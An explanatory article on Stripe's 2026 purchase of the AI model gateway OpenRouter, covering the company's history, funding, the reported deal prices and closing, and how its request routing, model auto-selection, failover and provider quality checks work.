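# Stripe's acquisition of OpenRouter

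## What are OpenRouter and Stripe?

OpenRouter is a New York company that sells access to other firms' AI models. Its customers, mostly software developers, connect to OpenRouter once and can then send requests to more than 400 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stripe is a payments company, with headquarters in San Francisco and Dublin, that businesses use to charge their customers. Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) put the price at more than $7 billion. On 10 November Stripe announced that it had completed the purchase, according to Stripe Japan's press release *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026).

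### One request to an AI model

Suppose a small firm sells an app that summarises contracts but has no AI model of its own. When a customer uploads a ten-page lease, the app sends the text, with an instruction to summarise it, to a company that runs a model. It does so through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The company's computers split the text into tokens, each roughly a fragment of a word, and run the model on them. The model generates the summary one token at a time, and the computers send it back to the app. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference, to distinguish it from the training that produced the model.

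Tokens are also the unit of billing. If the lease is 6,000 tokens and the summary is 500, the request costs about two and a half cents at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The app firm pays that bill. Its customer usually doesn't see it and instead pays the firm a subscription or a fee per document.

The model maker trains a model, and the provider, which may be a different company, runs it on its own or rented computers and sells the inference. OpenAI does both when it sells its models through its own API. Anthropic does the same with its Claude models, but Amazon and Google also sell Claude through their cloud services, Bedrock and Vertex, and bill the developers who buy it there. Any provider can run and sell an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained parameters. In *fun stories from building OpenRouter and where all this is going*, Alex Atallah (2025),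 OpenRouter's co-founder and chief executive, counted 23 providers for one such model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

If the firm uses five models from five makers, perhaps a cheap one to sort documents and an expensive one for difficult clauses, it may need five accounts, five contracts and five pieces of connecting code. The code takes the most work. Bispo explains in *How to Use the OpenRouter API to Access Multiple AI Models* that each provider has its own API, way of checking who is calling, limits on how many requests a customer may send and range of models. Some differences show up only in use. Atallah found that if a user closes the app halfway through an answer, some providers stop charging, some charge for the next twenty tokens and some charge for the whole answer.

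The work continues after the code runs. In *Investing in OpenRouter*, Midha (2025) compared building on language models to using electricity in the 1890s, because models became unavailable and prices changed overnight. Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had just invested in OpenRouter, but the complaint is common. Finance departments have a similar complaint. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) describes AI spending scattered across cloud bills, vendor invoices and engineering dashboards.

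A firm may need fewer than five contracts. Amazon's Bedrock sells models from several makers under one cloud contract, so a firm content with Amazon's selection already has something close to a single supplier.

A gateway such as OpenRouter stands between the app and all the providers, so the firm writes one integration, holds one account and gets one bill. The firm buys credit in advance and names a model in each request. OpenRouter converts the request to the provider's format, passes it on, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the credit. To change models, the developer edits the model's name in one line of code (Marks, 2026, *OpenRouter*). OpenRouter adds a percentage to the model's price. Marks gives the standard fee as 5.5%, so a customer who uses $1,000 of inference pays about $1,055. The share of customers' spending that an intermediary keeps is called its take rate. A customer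 that already has an account with a provider can also use the "bring your own key" option, in which requests still pass through the gateway but the provider bills the customer directly.

Because every request passes through it, a gateway can choose which model answers, or which provider runs a given model. This is called routing. If the first choice fails, the gateway can send the request to a backup, which is called failover.

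Using OpenRouter has drawbacks besides the fee. It adds about 30 milliseconds to each request, according to Atallah, which is little compared with the seconds a long answer takes. The customer's text also passes through one more company's systems, which Marks notes some large buyers cannot accept. Those buyers can instead run gateway software, such as the open-source LiteLLM, on their own servers. Marks lists Stripe among the companies using LiteLLM in April 2026.

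### How OpenRouter began

Atallah worked in cryptocurrency before AI. In 2017 he and Devin Finzer founded OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are tradable records of ownership of digital items such as pictures. These are unrelated to the tokens of language models. OpenSea's monthly trading fell from $5 billion in January 2022 to $255 million by November, according to Marks. Atallah left that year, in July according to Sun and colleagues, or in August according to Marks.

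ChatGPT appeared that November. OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else, and Atallah recalls that people assumed one company would take the whole market for inference. Several things in early 2023 made him doubt it. Some users wanted a model with different content rules, because OpenAI's models would sometimes refuse, for example, to continue a detective novel once it reached a murder. In February Meta released LLaMA, a small open-weight model that beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta reported. In March a Stanford group made a new model, Alpaca, for less than $600 by training LLaMA further on text that GPT-3 had generated. Atallah reasoned that if a custom model cost so little, there would soon be tens of thousands of them, and people would need somewhere to find out what each was good for.

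His first attempt, in April, was Window AI, a browser extension that let users choose which model a website would use. He built it on Plasmo, Louis Vichy's framework for browser extensions, and he and Vichy launched OpenRouter in May. The company dates its start to "early 2023".

OpenRouter began as a catalogue of models with usage statistics. Each open-weight model had one main provider and one backup, and the site named neither. Then more companies began to offer the same models with different prices, speeds and features. OpenRouter listed their offers side by side and became a marketplace. The marketplace also helped with closed models, whose makers do not release the parameters. Those makers could not keep up with demand, and spreading requests over several providers kept customers' apps running.

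Casado (2026), an early investor, writes in *OpenRouter & Stripe* that OpenRouter's first selling point was pooling small customers to get them better prices from model providers. Atallah says discovery came first and better prices followed.

Accounts also differ on who founded the company. OpenRouter (2025) named Atallah and Vichy in the press release announcing its first funding. CapitalG's *Leading OpenRouter's Series B* (2026) adds a third founder, chief operating officer Chris Clark, and a speaker's biography, AI Council's *Chris Clark*, also calls him a co-founder. Clark had earlier co-founded Grove Collaborative, an online seller of household goods, and joined OpenRouter in February 2025, according to The Org's *Chris Clark*. That was almost two years after the launch, so Atallah and Vichy started OpenRouter, and Clark seems to have received the title of co-founder later. All three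 signed the announcement of the sale to Stripe.

### Who paid for it

OpenRouter raised about $154 million from venture investors in three rounds, each a sale of new shares.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2025 | $12.5 million | Andreessen Horowitz | none reported |
| Series A | April 2025 | $28 million | Menlo Ventures | about $500 million |
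| Series B | May 2026 (announced) | $113 million | CapitalG | $1.3 billion |

OpenRouter announced its first two funding rounds together on 25 June 2025, for a total of $40 million. The Wall Street Journal reported the split between them and the valuation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, estimated the valuation slightly higher, at $547 million. Customers were then spending about $8 million a month through OpenRouter, or close to $100 million annualised (a recent month multiplied by twelve). Young companies usually quote annualised revenue too, but most of this $100 million was not OpenRouter's revenue, because it took a 5% cut at the time.

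CapitalG, which led the Series B, is a growth fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenRouter (2026) also lists as investors AMP PBC, Pace Capital, and the venture arms of the chip maker Nvidia and four business-software companies, ServiceNow, MongoDB, Snowflake and Databricks. Several of these investors have their own AI businesses, and Google's Gemini models are among those that OpenRouter sells. OpenRouter's announcement gave no valuation. The $1.3 billion figure comes from the New York Times, as cited in Shopifreaks' *OpenRouter raises $113M Series B led by CapitalG at $1.3B valuation* (2026).

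Sequoia Capital backed OpenRouter, though some accounts leave it out. According to OpenRouter's own pages, Sequoia took part in the funding announced in June 2025, and the company's "About" page has shown Sequoia's logo among its leading investors. Sequoia has no recorded part in the last round, the Series B, whose announcement names only Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo as existing investors who put in more.

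The sale to Stripe came twelve weeks after OpenRouter's Series B. On the day of the sale, OpenRouter (2026) described itself as a "90-person startup" with more than 10 million developers and companies as users.

### Stripe

Stripe lets online shops take card payments through an API. It collects the card details safely, sends the charge to the card network and the buyer's bank, waits for the bank's approval, and gets the money into the shop's account, so the shop doesn't have to deal with the banks and networks itself. Stripe also handles other ways of paying, screens for fraud, and tries to raise the share of charges that banks approve, because shops lose sales when banks decline honest customers.

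Besides payments, Stripe sells tools for subscriptions, invoices and sales tax, and its Atlas service helps founders set up a company. The billing tools can handle usage-based billing, in which a business charges for measured use, such as tokens, instead of a fixed subscription. The contract-summary firm could therefore already have been using Stripe to collect money from the people who upload leases. Stripe expected billing, invoicing, tax and related products to reach $1 billion in annualised revenue during 2026. Stripe counts all of the top AI companies among its more than 5 million business customers.

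The Irish brothers Patrick and John Collison founded Stripe in California in 2010 and still run it. Businesses received $1.9 trillion in payments through Stripe in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Stripe often compares this sum to 1.6% of the world's GDP. The comparison gives an idea of the scale, but the payments are not a share of GDP, because they count the full price of everything sold, including goods that one business sells to another, while GDP counts only the value added at each step. Stripe's own revenue is much smaller. The encyclopedia article *Stripe, Inc* puts it at $5.1 billion for 2024, about 0.36% of the payments that the growth figure implies for that year. The article also says Stripe had about 8,500 staff in 2025.

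Stripe is a private company, so its shares have no daily market price. Its $159 billion valuation comes from a February 2026 tender offer, in which investors and Stripe itself agreed to buy shares from current and former employees. The Collisons called the company "robustly profitable" at the time. Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed Stripe since 2010, was one of the buyers. The firm held shares in both companies when Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, so its partners had a financial interest in the deal they praised.

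### "Stripe for AI"

People compared OpenRouter to Stripe before the deal. Atallah called OpenRouter the AI equivalent of Stripe earlier in 2026, and OpenRouter wrote in August that people had for years called it "Stripe for LLMs" (large language models, which read and write text). CapitalG made the comparison too. Nearly everyone who makes it has a stake in OpenRouter, but much of it is sound. Both companies give customers one API for many incompatible suppliers and earn more as more business passes through them. Casado adds that both make it easy for a beginner to start and then have to keep the service running at enormous volume, with a backup ready whenever a supplier fails.

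However, Stripe collects what a business earns from its customers, while OpenRouter handles part of what the business spends. The contract-summary firm would use Stripe to collect subscriptions and OpenRouter to pay for inference.

The two companies also differ in what they pass along. A shop that charges $20 wants the same $20 whichever bank or network carries the payment, so Stripe can choose the route on cost and reliability alone. OpenRouter is in nearly the same position when it picks a provider for a model the customer has already chosen. Atallah calls inference a commodity in this sense, and wants Claude from Amazon to look exactly like Claude from Google. But when OpenRouter also picks the model, the customer may get a different answer. A cheaper model might, for example, miss the clause on rent increases when it summarizes the lease.

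## What was agreed, at what price, and when did the deal close?

Neither Stripe nor OpenRouter has published the price. Reporters' sources put it between just over $7 billion and just over $8 billion, apparently mostly in Stripe shares. Just under four months passed between the first press report of a sale and the announcement that it was complete.

### Talks and announcement

The first report seems to be The Information's *Startup OpenRouter Fields Multibillion-Dollar Takeover Interest*, published on 17 July 2026, about seven weeks after OpenRouter announced its Series B. People familiar with the matter told the news site that OpenRouter had discussed a sale to a bigger technology company for billions of dollars.

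On Thursday 23 July the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter. The Irish business site The Currency ran the article's opening under the title *Stripe in talks to buy buzzy AI model marketplace OpenRouter*. The Journal's sources said a deal could come soon, but that the talks could also fail or another buyer could appear. The Journal could not learn the exact price under discussion, but some of its sources thought OpenRouter "could fetch about $10 billion in a sale".

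The Journal therefore reported the $10 billion as some people's estimate of what OpenRouter might sell for, not as an offer from Stripe. Other outlets soon dropped the distinction. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) reported that Stripe was in talks to buy the company "for around $10 billion", as did Dina's *Stripe in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10bn* (2026). The Information also gave $10 billion on the afternoon of 23 July, without attributing the number to anyone. By August, SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) reported that the talks had opened "nearer to $10 billion". Stripe may have bargained the price down by a quarter, but the early number could equally have been what OpenRouter's side hoped for.

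In the same item, The Information reported that Databricks had also been in early discussions to buy OpenRouter. Databricks sells software for storing and analysing companies' data, and its venture arm was already an OpenRouter investor. The Journal's sources said that "a number of other big tech companies" had been considering deals too. There seems to be no report of an offer from Databricks or any other rival. Rival interest would help explain why the price rose so far above the May valuation, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed people, and a seller gains when the buyer believes it has competition.

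On Sunday 16 August, Sun and colleagues reported for Bloomberg that Stripe had finalised an agreement to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, but that the final price could change. Stripe's spokesperson would not comment on rumours, and OpenRouter also declined to comment.

The companies announced the agreement in separate statements on Wednesday 19 August. Stripe's press release quoted Patrick Collison and Atallah. OpenRouter promised users in a blog post that its name, product and roadmap would stay the same, with no change to their existing integrations, and that its routing would stay neutral.

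Neither company gave a price that day. A Stripe spokesperson declined to comment on the financial terms when Payments Dive asked. Stripe also left the price out of a letter it sent to investors on the same Wednesday, according to Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. Cleary Gottlieb, one of the law firms that represented OpenRouter, said of the terms only that they were not public in its notice about the sale, *OpenRouter to Sell to Stripe* (2026). A publicly traded company would normally have to disclose the main terms of a purchase that was large for its size, but Stripe and OpenRouter were both private, so what outsiders know about the price comes from anonymous sources.

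### The reported prices

Three figures for the price appeared around the announcement, and a fourth appeared two days later. The New York Times reported $7.5 billion and broke it down between the founders and the investors, according to The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* (2026). Axios reported more than $8 billion, and only Axios described the form of payment. On 21 August, Albergotti (2026) gave a round $8 billion in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, on the news site Semafor, and linked to the Financial Times.

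| Report | Date (2026) | Price | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, carried by The Currency | 23 July | about $10 billion | some sources' estimate of what a sale could bring |
| Bloomberg, by Sun and colleagues | 16 August | more than $7 billion | people familiar with the matter |
| New York Times, cited by The Next Web | 19 August | $7.5 billion: $1.5 billion to founders, $6 billion to investors | one person with knowledge of the terms |
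| Axios | 19 August | more than $8 billion, mostly in stock | its own unnamed sources |
| Semafor, by Albergotti | 21 August | $8 billion | link to the Financial Times |

Bloomberg's figure of more than $7 billion and the New York Times's figure of $7.5 billion may well refer to the same price. Axios' figure is at least half a billion dollars higher than the New York Times's, which is too large a difference to be rounding. Later coverage most often gives $7.5 billion, but the repetition adds little evidence. The Stack's *Stripe acquires OpenRouter, setting up a battle for AI routing business* and Payments Dive both took the figure from the New York Times, which relied on one person.

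No outlet has explained the difference, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The most likely one is the value of Stripe's shares. They don't trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price, and the $159 billion valuation dates from February's tender offer. Suppose the contract gave OpenRouter's owners $1 billion in cash and $6.5 billion in Stripe shares at the February price, for a total of $7.5 billion. Stripe told its investors in August that its revenue for the first half of the year had risen 41%, so somebody might reasonably think the whole company was now worth $180 billion. At that valuation, the shares would be worth about $7.4 billion and the same contract about $8.4 billion. A more cautious person might take 10% off the February price because the shares are hard to sell, and value the contract at about $6.9 billion.

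Another possible cause is retention pay, which a buyer promises to founders and employees if they stay for an agreed time. Some people count it as part of the price and others leave it out. US accounting rules generally treat a payment that a person loses by leaving as wages, not as part of the purchase price. If one source included the packages for OpenRouter's staff and another left them out, their totals could easily differ by several hundred million dollars.

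The New York Times's split is some reason to suspect that retention pay is involved. It gives the founders 20% of the money and the investors 80%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenRouter's funding rounds. If the reported valuations include the new money, the Series A and Series B together gave investors about 14% of the company. For investors to hold 80% in total, the seed investors would need to own about two-thirds of OpenRouter in return for $12.5 million, and founders almost never give up that much so early. The split also leaves nothing for the employees, who usually hold shares or options at a startup.

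Perhaps the $6 billion goes to all shareholders, including the founders, and the $1.5 billion is extra money for the founders to stay at Stripe. Or the source may have used "investors" loosely, to mean everyone except the founders. The $6 billion would then include the employees' share, but the founders' share would still be surprisingly small, unless they had sold some of their stock earlier.

Adjustments at closing probably matter less. Purchase contracts often adjust the price for the company's cash and debt on the closing day, which might be one reason Bloomberg's sources said the price could change. But OpenRouter had raised only about $154 million in total, so even if it had spent none of that, its cash could not explain a difference of half a billion dollars.

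### Payment in shares

If Axios is right about the form of payment, OpenRouter's backers mostly exchanged shares in one private company for shares in another, rather than "cashing out", as The Next Web wrote. They can turn the Stripe shares into cash if Stripe runs another tender offer that includes them, if they find a private buyer whom Stripe accepts, or if Stripe lists on a stock exchange. Stripe told investors in its August letter that it preferred to stay private, and Axios took this to mean that any listing was on indefinite hold. The sellers' return therefore depends on Stripe's value over the next few years.

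Paying in shares saves Stripe cash, and the reported prices are well above its entire 2024 revenue. But issuing new shares reduces the percentage of the company that existing shareholders own. If Stripe paid $8 billion, with between just over half and all of it in stock at the February valuation, the new shares would equal roughly 2.5% to 5% of the company. Stripe wrote in the same letter that being private lets it fund acquisitions without diluting its investors in this way, and that it had fewer shares outstanding than three years earlier despite its acquisitions. Stripe can pay in shares and still avoid this dilution if it buys back about as many as it issues, and it was one of the buyers in February's tender offer.

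### How large the deal was

Stripe paid $7.5 billion, almost six times the valuation investors had agreed to in May. If all shareholders were paid at the same rate, the investors who put in $113 million then would receive about $650 million for those shares. The price was also high compared with OpenRouter's sales. The Information's *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe* put $10 billion at about 70 times annualised revenue, which would make $7.5 billion more than 50 times.

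The Stack calls the purchase Stripe's largest ever. In the two years before it, Stripe had bought several other companies, all of which supply technical services to businesses. It paid about $1.1 billion for Bridge, which provides the technology for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. That deal closed in February 2025, and in June Stripe bought Privy, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, according to SiliconANGLE. Stripe then completed its purchase of Metronome, whose software handles usage-based billing, in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Completes Purchase of Billing Firm Metronome*.

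Even at the lowest reported price, OpenRouter cost more than six times as much as Bridge, partly because Stripe had grown between the two deals. Bridge's price was about 1.2% of Stripe's $91.5 billion valuation in February 2025. At $7.5 billion, OpenRouter's price was about 4.7% of Stripe's later valuation of $159 billion, so the purchase was still roughly four times as large relative to Stripe's value.

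At the same time, Stripe and the investment firm Advent International were pursuing a much larger deal to buy PayPal for a reported $53 billion.

### From signing to closing

After two companies sign a purchase agreement, ownership passes only at the closing, when the sellers hand over their shares and receive payment. Until then, the two companies must run their businesses separately, and US law penalises a buyer that takes control too early.

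OpenRouter wrote only that the acquisition was subject to "customary closing conditions" and that it expected the deal to close "in the coming weeks". These conditions usually include approval by the seller's shareholders, clearance under merger law, and no court order blocking the sale. The buyer can also normally refuse to close if the seller's business has been seriously harmed since the signing, or if important statements in the contract turn out to be false.

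Merger clearance usually determines when a deal can close. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before they complete a large deal. In 2026 the threshold was $133.9 million. Above roughly $535 million, companies of any size must file unless the deal is exempt. Every reported price for OpenRouter was more than ten times the higher threshold, so Stripe and OpenRouter almost certainly had to file.

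After filing, the companies generally have to wait 30 days. If officials have no concerns, they let the period run out or end it early, and the companies may close. If officials want to investigate further, they send both companies a long demand for documents and data, called a second request. The companies then cannot close until 30 days after both have complied, and in practice such an investigation often takes most of a year. The buyer can also withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which gives officials another 30 days to review the deal without issuing a second request.

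Stripe announced on 10 November, US time, that it had completed the purchase, 83 days after the agreement became public. The legal closing may have come slightly earlier, because Stripe Japan gives a date only for the announcement. Its release does not state the price, mention a regulator or explain the wait. There also seems to be no news report of a merger investigation. This is only weak evidence about whether a review took place, because US law keeps merger filings confidential and an ordinary review can begin and end without becoming public.

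The dates allow a guess about the merger review. Companies often need a few weeks after signing to prepare a filing. If Stripe and OpenRouter filed in early September, a single waiting period would have ended in early October, which fits OpenRouter's "coming weeks" fairly well. Withdrawing and refiling would have extended the wait to early November, just before Stripe's announcement. But a late first filing could also explain that timing, as could a delay unrelated to merger law, such as the paperwork for issuing private shares to many OpenRouter shareholders.

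A full investigation is much less likely, because 83 days would be unusually short for one. The two companies also competed little with each other, which gave officials less reason for concern. Stripe had been OpenRouter's payments provider since at least January, according to SiliconANGLE, so before the deal they were mainly supplier and customer.

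## How does OpenRouter decide where a request goes?

Developers usually name a model in each request and let OpenRouter choose only the provider. They can also have the Auto Router pick the model, but it probably handles less than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens. In November 2026 OpenRouter said the Auto Router was processing more than 2.5 trillion tokens a month, according to a post in Releasebot's *OpenRouter Release Notes* (2026). OpenRouter's total in August was already more than 10 trillion tokens a day, or about 300 trillion a month.

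OpenRouter can choose between providers for about 77% of requests, because those are for models that several providers run. The rest can go to only one provider.

### The path of a request

Suppose the contract-summary firm's app sends OpenRouter a lease and names an open-weight model. The request first reaches a nearby server run by Cloudflare, which operates servers in many cities for other firms' websites. Software there checks the customer's credit and the app's API key, which works like a password. It keeps recent copies of this information because checking OpenRouter's central database every time would be slower. OpenRouter checks the database more often when a customer has less than $10 left or a key is near its spending limit, so requests slow down until the customer adds credit.

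OpenRouter then removes the providers that can't take the request or that the customer has ruled out. If the request allows an answer of up to 4,000 tokens, OpenRouter removes providers with a lower limit. A request may also include tools, which are functions the model can call through the app, such as a search of the firm's earlier leases. For these requests, OpenRouter tries to use only providers that support tools. Customers can set a maximum price, list the providers they accept or refuse, and exclude providers that store their text or train on it, though this last filter is off by default. Every restriction leaves fewer backups, and if no provider meets all of them, the request fails.

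OpenRouter ranks the remaining providers, sends the request to one of them, and tries another if the first fails. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, and OpenRouter records the tokens used, the cost and the time taken. OpenRouter uses the timings and errors to rank providers for later requests, according to its *Uptime Optimization*.

OpenRouter calculates a provider's throughput by dividing the number of tokens in the answer by the time from sending the request to the end of the answer. A provider that takes two seconds to start and another five to generate a 500-token summary therefore has a throughput of about 71 tokens per second, even though it generated the text at 100 tokens per second. For customers who set their own speed requirements, OpenRouter uses measurements from the last five minutes.

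Within a conversation, however, OpenRouter tries to send follow-up requests to the same provider for ten minutes. If the app's user asks a second question about the lease, the app sends the whole lease again. A provider that has just read it can reuse some of its earlier computation, called a prompt cache, which saves time and usually money. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. Agents often send 20,000 to 90,000 tokens at each step, and without the cache a provider typically needs an extra five to ten seconds to read them.

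### How OpenRouter picks the provider

Until late October 2026, the default choice depended mainly on price. OpenRouter first set aside any provider with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picked at random from the cheapest remaining providers, with each provider's chance inversely proportional to the square of its price. It kept the others as backups.

Suppose three providers run the same model and charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Each provider's weight is one divided by its price squared, so the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and the providers get about 73%, 18% and 8% of the requests. The average price is about $1.35, compared with $2 if OpenRouter spread the requests evenly. Without the squaring, the cheapest provider would get only 55% of the requests, and the average price would be $1.64.

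Customers can change this result with a single setting. A price ceiling of $2, for example, excludes the most expensive provider, and the other two split the requests 80 to 20. Sorting by price or speed turns off the random choice, so OpenRouter always starts with the cheapest or fastest provider.

| Rule | $1 provider | $2 provider | $3 provider | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old default | 73% | 18% | 8% | $1.35 |
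| Old default, $2 provider recently down | 90% | 0% | 10% | $1.20 |
| Old default, price ceiling of $2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | $1.20 |
| Sort by price | 100% | 0% | 0% | $1.00 |
| Sort by speed, if the $3 provider is fastest | 0% | 0% | 100% | $3.00 |

The table gives the provider that OpenRouter tries first, so failures would change the averages.

On 28 October OpenRouter replaced this default, explaining that cheap providers had kept winning requests even when they were slow or unreliable. Providers could gain traffic only by cutting prices, which left them less money for the equipment that makes a service reliable. The ranking also depended almost entirely on the price of the tokens a model reads, so some providers set that price low and made up the difference on the tokens the model writes.

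Suppose one provider charges $0.80 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, while another charges $1 and $2. Summarizing the 6,000-token lease in 500 tokens costs 0.88 cents at the first provider and 0.70 cents at the second. A rule that used only the price of reading would still send the first provider 61% of the requests.

The new default estimates a "Routing Cost", OpenRouter's term for the full cost to the customer of getting a good answer, including the price paid, the time spent waiting, and the retries needed when a provider fails or returns something unusable. Releasebot reprints OpenRouter's summary: "what does one try cost, and how often does it work?"

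A simple way to combine the two is to divide the cost of one try by the share of tries that work. Suppose a slow provider charges 1 cent per request, the wait counts as another cent, and only 60% of its answers are usable. If a bad answer costs as much as a good one, a usable answer costs 3.3 cents on average. A faster provider charges 2 cents, its wait counts as half a cent, and 98% of its answers are usable, so a usable answer costs about 2.6 cents. The old rule would have favoured the slow provider four to one. OpenRouter's own calculation may be more complicated, but it should favour the fast provider for the same reason.

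OpenRouter tested the new default on live traffic. The wait for the first token fell by 16.9%, throughput rose by 16.3%, and 46% fewer requests ran into a provider that was too busy. The average cost per request rose by 6.0%, so a customer who had been spending $1,000 on inference would pay about $60 more, slightly more than OpenRouter's standard fee on that amount. That may be a good trade for a chatbot, whose users notice delays, but a poor one for a firm that summarises 10,000 old leases overnight, which can still sort providers by price.

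The change also made the default harder for outsiders to check. Customers could work out the old shares from a list of prices, but the new ranking depends on OpenRouter's measurements and the dollar value it assigns to each second of waiting.

More developers now depend on this ranking. On 16 November Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download open-weight models, began sending requests from its inference service through OpenRouter, initially for 160 models.

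### How the Auto Router picks a model

The Auto Router is nearly three years old, and OpenRouter has changed its method several times. In an earlier guide, OpenRouter described a version that used software from NotDiamond to choose a model for each prompt. By September 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Auto Router*, the router instead sorted each prompt into one of about 30 types of task, such as debugging code or customer support. It then looked for the models within the customer's chosen price range on which OpenRouter's users had spent the most for that type of task over the previous seven days.

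This method picked up new models quickly, because the ranking changed as soon as customers moved their spending. But customers may spend a lot on a model because it is expensive, or because they haven't tried a newer one. The type of task is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Summarising a standard one-page lease and a badly drafted 80-page one are the same type of task, but the second may need a better model. OpenRouter also found that the router had drifted towards very cheap models and left out many good ones.

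OpenRouter introduced the current version of the router on 6 November. The router first removes the models that the customer's settings don't allow. A small, fast model then rates eleven aspects of the request in one step, including the kind of task, its difficulty, whether speed matters and whether more thinking would help. The router combines these ratings with current prices, benchmark results and the state of the prompt cache to pick a model and a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenRouter then chooses the provider as it does for a request that names its model.

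If the app's user first asks for a summary of the lease, the router might pick a cheap model. If the user then asks a harder question, such as whether the clause on rent increases conflicts with local law, the router can switch to a stronger model or keep the same one and raise its reasoning effort. Keeping the same model is often better, because a new one has to process the lease from the beginning. In OpenRouter's trial, the router kept the same model for nearly nine in ten agent steps. It is more likely to switch when an error recurs or when code fails its tests after an edit.

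The extra step adds a delay that a user would notice before a short answer. In OpenRouter's live test, the router made its choice within 0.65 seconds for 90% of requests, down from 1.96 seconds for the previous version. The gateway's ordinary delay is far shorter, at 0.03 seconds according to Atallah.

Customers can restrict the router to certain models and choose a low, medium or high cost tier. They can also ask for a record of the models it considered and the reason for its choice. A separate version, Auto Code, starts with more expensive models and gives more weight to speed, because programmers had complained about the general router. OpenRouter says the routers add nothing to the price of the selected model, but it advises developers who already know the best model for their work to keep using that model.

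### Failover

If a provider returns a server error or is too busy to accept a request, OpenRouter automatically sends the request to the next provider of the same model, unless the customer has turned this off. If two providers each fail on 2% of requests and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only 0.04%. In practice the benefit is often smaller, because demand for a popular model can overload several providers at once, and a large provider's outage sends its customers to the others.

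Developers can list backup models in order for when switching providers doesn't help, either because every provider of a model is down or because a document is too long for the model. By default, any error, including a refusal by a content filter, can cause OpenRouter to try the next model, according to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*. The customer pays only for the model that answers.

Failover still adds delay, because OpenRouter has to wait for the first attempt to fail before it starts the second. A backup model may also do the job worse. The contract-summary firm might prefer an error message to a summary from a model it has never tested on leases. If so, it can leave the list of backups empty.

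### Why the same model can give different answers

Open-weight models accounted for about 70% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers paid for in October 2026. Providers of the same open-weight model all start with the same published parameters but run it with different software and settings, so the quality of their answers can differ.

Many providers round a model's parameters so they take up less memory, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The provider then needs fewer chips, but the rounding can make answers worse. A provider may also accept shorter documents or return shorter answers than the model allows. A request to summarize a long lease might then return an error or a summary that stops halfway.

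Tool calls cause trouble more often. To search the firm's earlier leases, a model generates text containing the search function's name and the search terms. The provider's software has to recognise this text and convert it into a structured command for the app. Each new model writes its tool calls in its own way, so the conversion software often has mistakes at first. The app may then receive a broken command or none.

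Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found large differences between providers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b six days after its release in August 2025. Most of the gap had closed by September. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, attributed such early gaps to the time providers need to get a new model running well, and wrote that OpenRouter didn't believe any of them had lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter depends on these providers for its supply, so it has a reason not to criticize them, but the quick improvement supports Clark's explanation.

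It is less clear how much harm compression does. OpenRouter warns in its routing guide that heavily compressed versions can perform worse, and lets customers exclude them. However, *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reported that compression alone had no measurable effect on the quality of tool calls, and attributed most problems to faulty conversion software. It also cited an analysis by Florian Brand in which providers with very different levels of compression had nearly identical median scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Tool calls and multiple-choice questions are fairly short tasks, so these results don't rule out damage to work such as summarising a long contract.

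OpenRouter first dealt with the problem in October 2025 by manually choosing a group of reliable providers for each of five models. Developers could select a model's group by adding a word to the model's name. OpenRouter chose the providers using its own tests, error records and the lists of providers that customers had blocked. In March 2026 it replaced these fixed groups with Auto Exacto, an automatic system that now runs by default on every request that includes tools.

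Auto Exacto compares the providers of each model on speed, errors in tool calls and benchmark scores. At launch, it put providers with enough data and no unusual problems first, those with too little data next, and those with unusually poor results last. Within each group the normal ranking still applied.

For the error rate, OpenRouter checks whether each tool call is readable, names a tool that exists and has the right form. A request counts as an error if even one of its calls is faulty. For the benchmarks, OpenRouter tests each provider repeatedly on GPQA Diamond and on a simulated airline help desk, where the model has to use tools to deal with customers' requests. It sets a threshold two standard deviations below the median score from roughly the first three weeks of testing, and providers that score below it move down the list. If the median is 55% and the standard deviation is 4 points,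 the threshold is 47%. The threshold then stays fixed, so it may be too lenient for a model whose testing began at launch, when many providers were still having problems.

Oliva reported that in the first two days of the wider launch, error rates fell by 88% for the model GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to around 1%. They fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and by 16% for DeepSeek V3.2, whose score on the airline test also rose from 69% to 74%. These figures compare the days before and after the change, so some of the improvement could have come from providers fixing their software or from a different mix of requests. Still, the drops for the two GLM models are so large that Auto Exacto probably caused most of them.

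The error rate covers only the form of a tool call. If the model searches for leases from 2015 when the user asked about 2025, the call counts as correct. The airline test can catch such mistakes, but only in its own simulated tasks.

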